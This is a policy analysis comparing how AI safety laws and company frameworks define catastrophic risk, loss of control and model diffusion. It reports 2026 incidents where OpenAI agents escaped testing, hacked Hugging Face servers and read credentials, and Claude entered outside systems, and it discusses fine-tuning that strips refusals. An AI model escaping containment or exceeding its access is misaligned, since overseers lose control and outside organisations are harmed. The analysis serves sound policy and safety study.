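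The financial loss is also hard to classify. The $10 billion loss in the earlier example is ten times California's figure, though far below OpenAI's. Spoiled food and burned-out machinery are certainly "property", but most of the loss may be missed wages and sales, and it is doubtful whether income that people never received qualifies. New York's original phrase, "rights in money or property", gave prosecutors a better argument for including that income.

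The pathogen case is simpler under the state laws than under the companies' frameworks. Casualties count whether or not quarantine later stops the outbreak, so nobody has to decide whether the epidemic was "inevitable".

Under SB 53's definition, a leak of model weights matters only as a step toward a later attack, even if the copies can never be recalled. The law does require a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights against theft. A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems might meet the definition if the escape cost the developer more than $1 billion in lost trade secrets, since evading control is on the list of conduct and weights are arguably intangible property. The escape would then qualify because of the developer's commercial loss, not because nobody could recall the model.

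The ruling group that cannot be removed does not meet the definition, which does not mention elections, fundamental rights or public institutions. Harm to these counts only to the extent that someone dies, suffers serious injury or loses property. An AI-run attack that destroyed $20 million worth of voting machines might ruin an election, but the loss would be 2 percent of the $1 billion threshold.

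If the group's unsupervised drones killed 51 protesters in one afternoon to keep it in power, the massacre could qualify, but the group's hold on power would not. The massacre would not qualify either if it counted as lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion does not cover state or city authorities.

The Assembly committee warned in its analysis that persuasive chatbots could undermine democratic institutions, and it quoted a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on people who might use powerful AI systems to "suppress dissent". It also described how dependence on a few models could expose hospitals and banks to the same failure. The definition mentions none of these dangers. Under SB 1047's clause on other grave harms, someone could have argued that losing every means of removing a government damages public security as badly as mass casualties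 do, although a court might well have disagreed.

### Which incidents must hurt someone first

SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Two of the four require a death or bodily injury.

| Event | Must someone be hurt before it is reportable under SB 53? | RAISE Act as first signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or takes the weights without permission | Yes, by death or bodily injury | No, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm |
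| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm is necessary, but it can be to property alone | Critical harm is necessary |
| Developers lose control of a model | Yes, by death or bodily injury | No, if the model acted on its own or its weights escaped, and this showed an increased risk |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but this must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it | No, if it was a critical failure of controls that showed an increased risk |

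New York has since adopted California's list of reportable incidents. SB 1047 was closer to the first version of the RAISE Act because it required a report on any theft or escape of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An early draft of SB 53 also covered more incidents, but legislators responded to opponents by narrowing some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

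This change matters most for irreversible events that come before any injury. If criminals copy a dangerous model on March 1 and use it to poison someone on September 1, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in September, when the copies may have been circulating for six months. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer would have to report the same theft within five days of learning that its model was involved.

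California normally gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and stolen weights do not meet it until someone has been harmed, however imminent the danger.

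The Assembly committee seems to have expected the statute to cover more. It writes, for example, that a developer would have to notify law enforcement if it discovered that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. But a finished bioweapon that nobody has used has not harmed anyone, so this example is hard to fit into any of the statute's categories unless the model also deceived its developer.

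The reporting requirements also leave a gap for financial harm. If thieves used stolen weights to take $900 million from bank accounts without hurting anyone, the theft would not meet the injury requirement, and the loss would be below the $1 billion threshold. SB 53's whistleblower protections contain a second definition, which includes stolen weights that lead to property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they speak up, and does not extend what companies must report.

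The whistleblower rules let an employee ask a court for an injunction without having to show irreparable harm, the usual requirement. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules.

### The case for thresholds that people can count

California's legislature wanted "standardized, and objective reporting", and numerical thresholds help with that because a judge can count 51 casualties more easily than predict whether a political change is permanent. Companies should also be able to find out beforehand what the law requires, since the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

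The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made a related argument about SB 53's whistleblower protections. They asked for a "brightline threshold" and complained that a phrase such as "specific and substantial danger" was inherently subjective. The same complaint would apply to "irreversible" or "irremediable", although the groups were not discussing the casualty figures.

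In a discussion of the *Guide to SB 1047*, one commenter objected that courts could easily stretch the bill's clause on other grave harms to suit the politics of the moment. The reply was that judges would follow the text. Under the text, an unlisted harm must be as severe as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but a judge would still have to decide how severe a harm is when it can't be quantified.

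Numerical thresholds provide more certainty in incident reports than in risk assessments, because officials can count the dead after an attack. Before one, a developer has to judge whether its model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties, and no test can distinguish an attack that would kill 49 people from one that would kill 51. The remaining terms are also open to dispute, since California defines neither "serious injury" nor "single incident". The figures therefore make the law look more precise than it is when a developer is deciding what to test.

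An open clause would also burden companies less under SB 53 than under the vetoed SB 1047. A vague definition in SB 1047 could have made it illegal to release a model. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do about a risk and then keep to it. A company might have to write two pages on dependence or concentration of power, which would be much easier than withholding its product.

The committee quotes the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 to explain why lawmakers have to act under uncertainty. The report warned that waiting for stronger evidence of a danger could "even make mitigation impossible". This argument from irreversibility supports giving some attention to whether a harm is permanent, but the bill limits its scope only by the size of the harm.

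Legislators could combine the two approaches by keeping the death and dollar figures for incident reports and penalties, and adding a duty to describe any foreseeable harm that the developer thinks nobody could undo. California's review process is unlikely to produce such a change by itself. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no such duty for "catastrophic risk". From 2028, New York's new AI office can use its annual report to recommend changes to any part of that state's act.

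### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the act mirrors the California and New York laws and also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), the act's main addition is a yearly independent audit. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with enacted frontier-model laws.

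Congress came close to blocking such laws in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) reports that an early version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large federal budget act, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which legislators removed before passage. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a later White House executive order meant to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, though an executive order does not itself repeal a state statute. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

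California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. Even without pre-emption, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York's amended act has a similar option, but developers that use it must also send the state copies of their federal reports.

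## International safety reports and the permanence of lost control

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned in 2023, defines loss of control as people permanently losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, though its glossary has no entry for "irreversible". Meta's 2026 framework also makes permanence part of its definition, while the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 include losses of control that people can reverse. This difference affects whether loss of control covers the 2026 incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, because people later stopped the agents.

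### What the Safety Report treats as irreversible

Governments asked for the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations such as the EU, the OECD and the UN. The nominees comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The Report is not binding and makes no specific policy recommendations, but lawmakers use it, as the California Assembly committee did when it analyzed SB 53.

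*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the publication of a model's weights irreversible because nobody can roll back every copy. Its glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and doesn't include whether the harm can be undone. A separate chapter on resilience covers recovery and lists measures such as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups. Whether a harm is irremediable therefore depends partly on what people prepared beforehand. For example, a hospital that loses its records can restore them if it kept a copy offline.

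The 2025 edition warned that waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible. The 2026 edition is milder about delay. Its summary says that waiting can leave society vulnerable to serious harm, but that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work. This is close to Sunstein's point that either choice may involve lasting losses.

Two political agreements from the same period focus on the severity of harm and do not require it to be permanent. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and listed problems of control among the risks. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable.

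The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues chose this scope to complement the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The narrower scope leaves out some clear examples of irremediable harm, such as the exposure of a patient's diagnosis.

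### Two tests for regaining control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio and colleagues keep this wording in the summary and glossary of the 2026 edition, but in the chapter on loss of control they write that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

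These definitions can give different answers, because the glossary's depends on what people know and the chapter's depends on what recovery would take. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to 10,000 computers, and for two days nobody knows how to stop it. An engineer then finds a command that shuts down every copy at no cost. The glossary's definition applies for those two days, because there was no clear path to regaining control, but the chapter's does not, because regaining it was never costly. Now suppose the only way to remove the agent is to switch off a country's data centers for a month. The path is clear, so the glossary's definition does not apply, but the cost is extreme, so the chapter's does.

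The chapter's test matches the relative sense of "irreversible", in which people can restore the earlier state only at extraordinary cost. The glossary's test is easier to apply in an emergency because people can say whether they see a way to regain control even if they cannot estimate the cost.

Each test limits the definition to very capable systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and prevent people from taking countermeasures. An agent that briefly leaves a test environment may need only the first of these abilities. Experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever have all of them. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

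The chapter covers "active" loss of control, in which an AI system itself undermines human control, but not the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control.

### How the definitions differ

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), one of several attempts to sort out the terminology, found no common, clear definition of loss of control in AI research, and too little material in other safety-critical industries to build one. The four texts compared here differ on what people lose and on whether the loss must be permanent to count.

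| Text | What people lose | Must they be unable to regain it? | Does a temporary escape count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026 | Anyone's control over one or more AI systems | Yes, or only at extreme cost or with no clear path | Only if recovery is extremely costly, or while nobody sees a way back |
| Code of Practice | The ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Yes |
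| Meta, 2026 | The ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems that could have a significant impact | Yes, they "cannot feasibly regain" it | No |
| SB 53 | The developer's or user's control, which the model evades | No | Yes, but the law also requires a risk of mass casualties or very large losses |

The Code by Samwald and colleagues makes loss of control a compulsory risk without saying how long it has to last, so losing control for an hour is enough. The word "reliably" broadens the definition further, because people cannot reliably shut down a model if the shutdown command works only nine times out of ten. Meta's definition omits "reliably", so under it those people have arguably not lost the ability to shut the model down.

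Meta's list also includes "contain", which the Code's does not. If an agent leaves its test environment but stops as soon as someone tells it to, people have lost only the ability to contain it. To count this escape as a loss of control under the Code, one would have to argue that people failed to direct the agent reliably.

The texts also differ on whose control matters. Under the Safety Report, control is lost only when a system is outside *anyone's* control. If thieves steal a model and use it to commit fraud, the developer can no longer shut it down, but the thieves can, so the theft is not a loss of control. The Code refers only to "humans", so it is unclear whether the thieves' control would count. Under SB 53, the model itself must evade its developer or user, so theft alone would not qualify.

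SB 53 has no test for whether control can be regained, but a model that evades control creates a catastrophic risk under the law only if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The difference between the Code and the Safety Report is probably deliberate. Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups that drafted the Code. The Code does describe harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse", but as a separate characteristic of risks in general. The two texts also have different purposes. The Report focuses on particularly severe scenarios, while signatory companies use the Code's definition to decide what to assess, long before anyone could know how long a loss of control would last.

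### Temporary escapes and permanent harm

Whether people regain control of an AI system is a different question from whether the harm is permanent. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a simple agent might spread to thousands of old internet routers and exchange weather reports forever. Nobody could remove every copy, but the damage would be slight.

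Harm can also be irreversible when operators regain control. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant ignores its operators for ten minutes and releases gas that kills 60 people, and the operators then regain control. The Code's definition covers this case, and SB 53's probably does too. Under the definitions in the Safety Report and Meta's framework, it is not a loss of control, although both documents discuss other ways AI systems can cause accidents.

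Researchers disagree about whether losing control of an AI is a harm in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes one view that it is, because people suffer psychologically when they lose control, whatever happens next. The more common view is that loss of control is a dangerous condition that may lead to harm. On that view, how long it lasts matters mainly because the system has more opportunities to do damage the longer it is out of control.

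This helps explain why Meta requires permanence. Its assumption that catastrophic harm would "eventually" follow is much more plausible if people can never regain control. The interim report's point counts against this assumption, but Meta partly avoids the problem by limiting its definition to systems with the potential for significant real-world impact, which would exclude the agents on the old routers.

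### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

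OpenAI later found that the agents had affected more outside organizations and services than it had first reported, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team.

Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations in three separate incidents, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. The earliest was in April, according to ANI's *Anthropic AI Breaches 3 Firms in Cyber Test* (2026). A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the models connected to the internet, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity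 evaluations and described the incidents as operational failures, not failures of the models' alignment. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

| Definition | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026 | No, because people regained control | No, for the same reason |
| Code of Practice | Probably, because OpenAI could not reliably direct them | Unclear |
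| Meta, 2026 | No, because people regained control | No, for the same reason |
| SB 53 | They probably evaded control, but the known harm was far below the threshold | They probably did not evade control, and the known harm was far below the threshold |

The Anthropic case is difficult because it is unclear whether anyone lost control. Anthropic could argue that it was able to stop Claude at any time and simply gave it the wrong boundary. The best reply is that reliably directing a model includes making it stop when it reaches a real company's systems. On that reading, the Code also covers the Anthropic case.

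The cause matters more under SB 53, because a model has to *evade* control. OpenAI's agents got past security measures meant to contain them, whereas Claude used a connection that people had left open. Neither case came close to California's casualty or damage thresholds. But a catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable danger, and the harm need not have happened, so a minor escape can still be evidence that a developer should plan for a worse one.

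Some effects of the Hugging Face breach may also outlast the escape. Hugging Face and OpenAI can remedy the exposure of passwords and keys by replacing them, but the owners of the downloaded code cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy. The practical harm may be small, because a single known company was responsible and could delete the files. If the agents had passed the code on to strangers, regaining control of the agents would not have recovered it.

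### The European Union's response

In October 2026, Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The AI Office had by then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Even a brief escape violates that principle if it is taken literally, but the principle is a political statement, not a legal definition.

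Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument may conflict with the Act's research exemption. If it succeeds, it will matter that the Code does not mention regaining control, because a signatory that had assessed only permanent loss of control would have left out part of the risk the Code requires it to assess. Bengio and colleagues list both OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories.

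### Whether loss of control should have to be permanent

The main reason for requiring permanence is to separate catastrophes from faults. If an office chatbot keeps sending emails for a minute after someone presses "stop", its user has briefly lost control of it. Few people would class this with a system that nobody can ever shut down. Engineers can find and fix the cause of a temporary failure, but they may not get the chance after a permanent one. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction when they separate their scenarios from the unintended behavior of present-day systems.

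The Frontier Model Forum's argument for a narrow scope applies here too, because a company can't stop development over every chatbot that gets out of control. The Code's severity assessment addresses part of this problem by letting a signatory identify a risk and still conclude that a particular form of it is minor.

The case against requiring permanence is that people can often judge it only afterwards. On the first day of an escape, engineers may not know how many systems an agent has reached or whether it has left a copy somewhere. OpenAI's count of affected organizations grew after its first disclosure, and Anthropic disclosed its earliest case about three months after it happened. An emergency plan that applied only once control was impossible to regain would start too late to help.

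This objection is weaker when a developer is assessing risks in advance. Before an attack happens, a developer can estimate how many people it might kill. It can likewise assess whether an escape could become permanent, for instance because the model can copy itself to other computers.

A definition that requires permanence also makes it hard to learn from near misses. In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The escapes of 2026 do not contradict that conclusion, because people regained control. But under the chapter's definition, an escape counts as a loss of control only if recovery is impossible or extremely costly, so even the first confirmed case would be that severe. This limits how far the absence of confirmed cases can be used as evidence of safety.

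It makes sense to use the Code's broader wording when deciding which events to record and investigate, and to consider permanence when ranking the worst outcomes. Meta already does something similar. Its definition requires permanence, but it tests for two outcomes that people could recover from, for example by pausing development until they have better tests. These are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta chose them because many of the ways people could permanently lose control involve these same failures.

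Meta has not yet included losing the ability to contain a model, the closest match to what happened at Hugging Face. Its framework lists this as an "emerging" outcome that needs more research, along with people gradually losing the ability to oversee AI because they have come to depend on it.

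## Whether the definitions cover the spread of models and knowledge

Most of these documents treat the spread of model weights as a route to other harms, not as a harm in itself. They differ mainly in when they address it. The Code of Practice and the frameworks of OpenAI and Meta require developers to consider it before they release a model, while the incident rules of California and New York cover stolen weights only after someone has died or been injured.

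### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a company runs a model on its own servers, customers use it through an interface and never get a copy of it. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters quickly or switch the model off. It can stop the model from giving more answers, though it can't take back those already given.

A model's weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or control its use. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one don't have to replace it.

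OpenAI lists three arguments a developer can make for why malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: the model reliably refuses to help, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. A developer that publishes the model's weights can make only the first argument.

Refusals are weak protection because people can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that safeguards added after training have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated attackers have both. Releasing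 an open-weight model may also help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models.

A stolen model, unlike a published one, might be recovered, because the thief may keep the only outside copy and the police could seize it, although nobody could be sure that no other copies remained. But theft also gives attackers the model without giving it to researchers and defenders.

### Weights, methods and knowledge

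Model weights, methods and dangerous knowledge spread in different ways. Weights are useful only to someone with suitable computers, and they lose some of their value as better models appear. A method, such as one for training a model or removing its safeguards, also works on models that don't exist yet. Knowledge can be used without a model, so someone who learned from a model how to fix a failed laboratory procedure could still do it after every copy of that model was deleted.

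Researchers already handle the three separately. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight OpenAI model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They only outlined their method and did not release the resulting weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had filtered out texts containing certain biological knowledge. They published the models and the code but not the filtered-out texts.

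### How each document treats diffusion

Samwald and colleagues count theft, release choices and how easily attackers can remove a model's safeguards as sources of risk in the Code. A signatory therefore has to consider publication when it looks for dangers, even though the harm it assesses is usually a later attack.

The Code's remedies suit models hosted by their developers better than models whose weights are published. If a risk is unacceptable, a signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a recall of published weights can do little more than take down the official download page. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a signatory that foresees an unacceptable risk to make sure, before proceeding, that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". The signatory's safety margin must also allow for later gains in capability. This is a demanding standard for weights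 that others can keep improving for years. The Code also suggests releasing a model in stages and keeping the weights private at first, which preserves the option value that Arrow and Fisher described.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and neither lists deliberate publication of weights as an incident. The first version of the RAISE Act came closer to treating the spread of models as important in itself, because it included rules on thefts and risky releases that the amendments removed.

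Meta's framework goes furthest in covering the spread of dangerous knowledge. Two of its three chemical and biological outcomes are the "proliferation" of weapons, and one scenario is a small, low-skilled group gaining the scientific ability to do complex laboratory work. This scenario can occur without anyone using a weapon. The spread of such ability can qualify as irremediable, since nobody can make the group forget what it has learned. OpenAI also describes its Critical risk in biology as "proliferating the ability" to create a new threat, but it judges how serious that risk is by the deaths that could follow.

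| Document | Role of diffusion | Is diffusion enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | A source of other risks | For an incident report, yes, if someone steals the weights; for a systemic risk, only if the signatory lists it as one |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | A step toward a catastrophic risk | No |
| RAISE Act as first signed | A possible sign of increased risk | Yes, for reporting a theft that showed such an increase |
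| OpenAI | A reason for new tests | No |
| Meta | A reason for new tests; the spread of weapons ability is also an outcome | Yes, for weapons ability, if the other criteria are met |
| International AI Safety Report | An irreversible step that makes misuse easier | The Report imposes no duties |

### Testing a model before its weights are public

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires new tests when a change in how the company offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights, makes the earlier assessment out of date. Testers should then fine-tune the model to approximate what an attacker could get out of it. Meta has a similar rule, which also applies if customers can fine-tune a model through an interface. Meta trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. Signatories to the Code must match the skills of the attackers in their risk scenarios, and the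 Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do so.

OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use models. It promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. OpenAI can respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards to a model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, it can warn people but cannot add safeguards to their copies. Because techniques keep improving, Meta's "upper bound" can only be an estimate based on the tools available at the time of the test.

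Meta's rules could in practice prevent it from publishing most models above the High threshold. Such a model needs safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", and for an open release Meta has to consider attackers who can train the model further. Few existing safeguards would meet that requirement. However, Meta's example of an acceptable result for external release is much easier to meet. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and 40 percent of the time under typical attacks. Meta gives no separate figures for open releases, where someone can train the refusals away.

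OpenAI applied its own approach before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not fine-tune the larger model to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions for biology, with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking challenges.

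The results show why testing only the released version is not enough. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. The fine-tuned version still beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and by one point. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

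Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what others could achieve. Their training data was limited, and better tools might raise the scores. This uncertainty matters more for an open release than for a hosted model, because a developer that turns out to be wrong can't withdraw an openly released model.

Their reassuring result is also based on the models of 2025. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its closed model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models usually trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match Astra between March and September 2027, and a developer running the same test then could get a very different result.

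### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can try to make a published model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, so that attackers have nothing to uncover. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model trained without that reduction.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered more strictly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and compared them. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens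 (word fragments), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge but can still use it if someone supplies a relevant text with the question. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues tested the knowledge of fairly small models with multiple-choice questions, which does not show whether a capable model could help someone build a weapon.

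They also doubt that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack of that length costs about 50 dollars in computing time.

The greater obstacle may be obtaining suitable training material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. But datasets can spread just as weights can, and if one group posts the material online, everyone after them pays only for the computing. A filtered model may therefore be safe when its developer publishes it and become much less safe once someone posts such a dataset.

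Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, in five sizes up to 3 billion parameters, and left out proteins from viruses, though these sequences were readily available. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

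*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a way to make knowledge harder to restore, by filtering the data and also suppressing the knowledge during the original training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The tests used medical texts, so the result may not carry over to weapons knowledge. Even if the same multiple applied to the models of O'Brien and colleagues, the computing cost of restoring the knowledge would rise from about 50 dollars to about 1,000.

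Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They took the published models of O'Brien and colleagues and rewrote some of the weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which changed how quickly the models learned but not what they answered. The filtered model's advantage could then disappear or reverse. This shows that the amount of fine-tuning a model withstands in one test isn't a fixed property of the model. Their attacks lasted only 293 steps, however, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000.

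Before publishing weights, a developer therefore needs to estimate what an attacker would have to spend, including on data, to restore the missing ability, and how that cost might fall. None of the definitions requires such an estimate, although a signatory could use one to show that its risks "will remain acceptable" under the Code.

### The case for one more release

If similar models are already public, withholding another one protects few people, because an attacker can use what is available. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most biology evaluations. They concluded that the added, or marginal, risk was small. They had not fine-tuned the competing models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which strengthens the argument for release.

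A developer that withholds a model also gives up the benefits of openness. Meta argues that outsiders can inspect an open model and check its developer's assessment. For example, Rosati and colleagues could test the filtering safeguard of O'Brien and colleagues only because the models were public. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models make power less concentrated. In cybersecurity, a model that finds flaws can help defenders patch them, although a patch protects only the defenders who install it.

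Several of the documents apply this reasoning in their rules. The "net new" criterion excludes outcomes that people could already bring about without the relevant kind of AI. California's exclusion for public information is similar but narrower, because it doesn't cover information that people can get only from another model. OpenAI also considers dangerous models from other developers when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, and its marginal-risk clause allows it to lower those safeguards under certain conditions. It can later restore the safeguards on a model it serves itself, but not on one whose weights it has published.

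Under the Code, a model is exempt from the security commitments if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights are public. This makes sense for a general-purpose model, because a thief could download a better one for free. But the drafters do not explain how to compare models with different strengths. For example, it is unclear whether a model would still need protection if it were worse than a public one at coding and languages but better at virology. The exemption also does not require the public model to be safe, or its developer to have signed the Code, so one company's careless release could end the security duty for many others.

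### How the baseline moves

Marginal risk depends on the starting point, which each release can change. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task without AI, and companies accept an increase of up to 5 percentage points. If each new open-weight model raises the share by 3 points and is compared only with the previous model, every release passes. After six releases, 23% of novices can complete the task. If the companies had compared each model with the original 5%, the second release would have failed because the total increase was 6 points.

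Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any single large jump.

OpenAI avoids part of the problem by using a fixed date. Its High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so later open-weight models don't make the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI compares its models with other companies' when it decides which safeguards are sufficient.

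Meta now compares outcomes with what people could do without general-purpose AI, but other parts of its framework allow a moving baseline. It defines an uplift study as an experiment that compares people using a model with a control group limited to existing resources, including "existing AI models". Such a study measures what the new model adds to existing ones, not the total that AI has added.

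The same ambiguity affects Meta's cybersecurity scenarios. They cover attacks that cost much less than would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and Meta defines Frontier AI as models that it is developing. Taken literally, this definition leaves other companies' public models in the comparison. Meta probably meant to exclude all advanced AI, as its "net new" criterion does, but an assessor who followed the definition could reach a different result.

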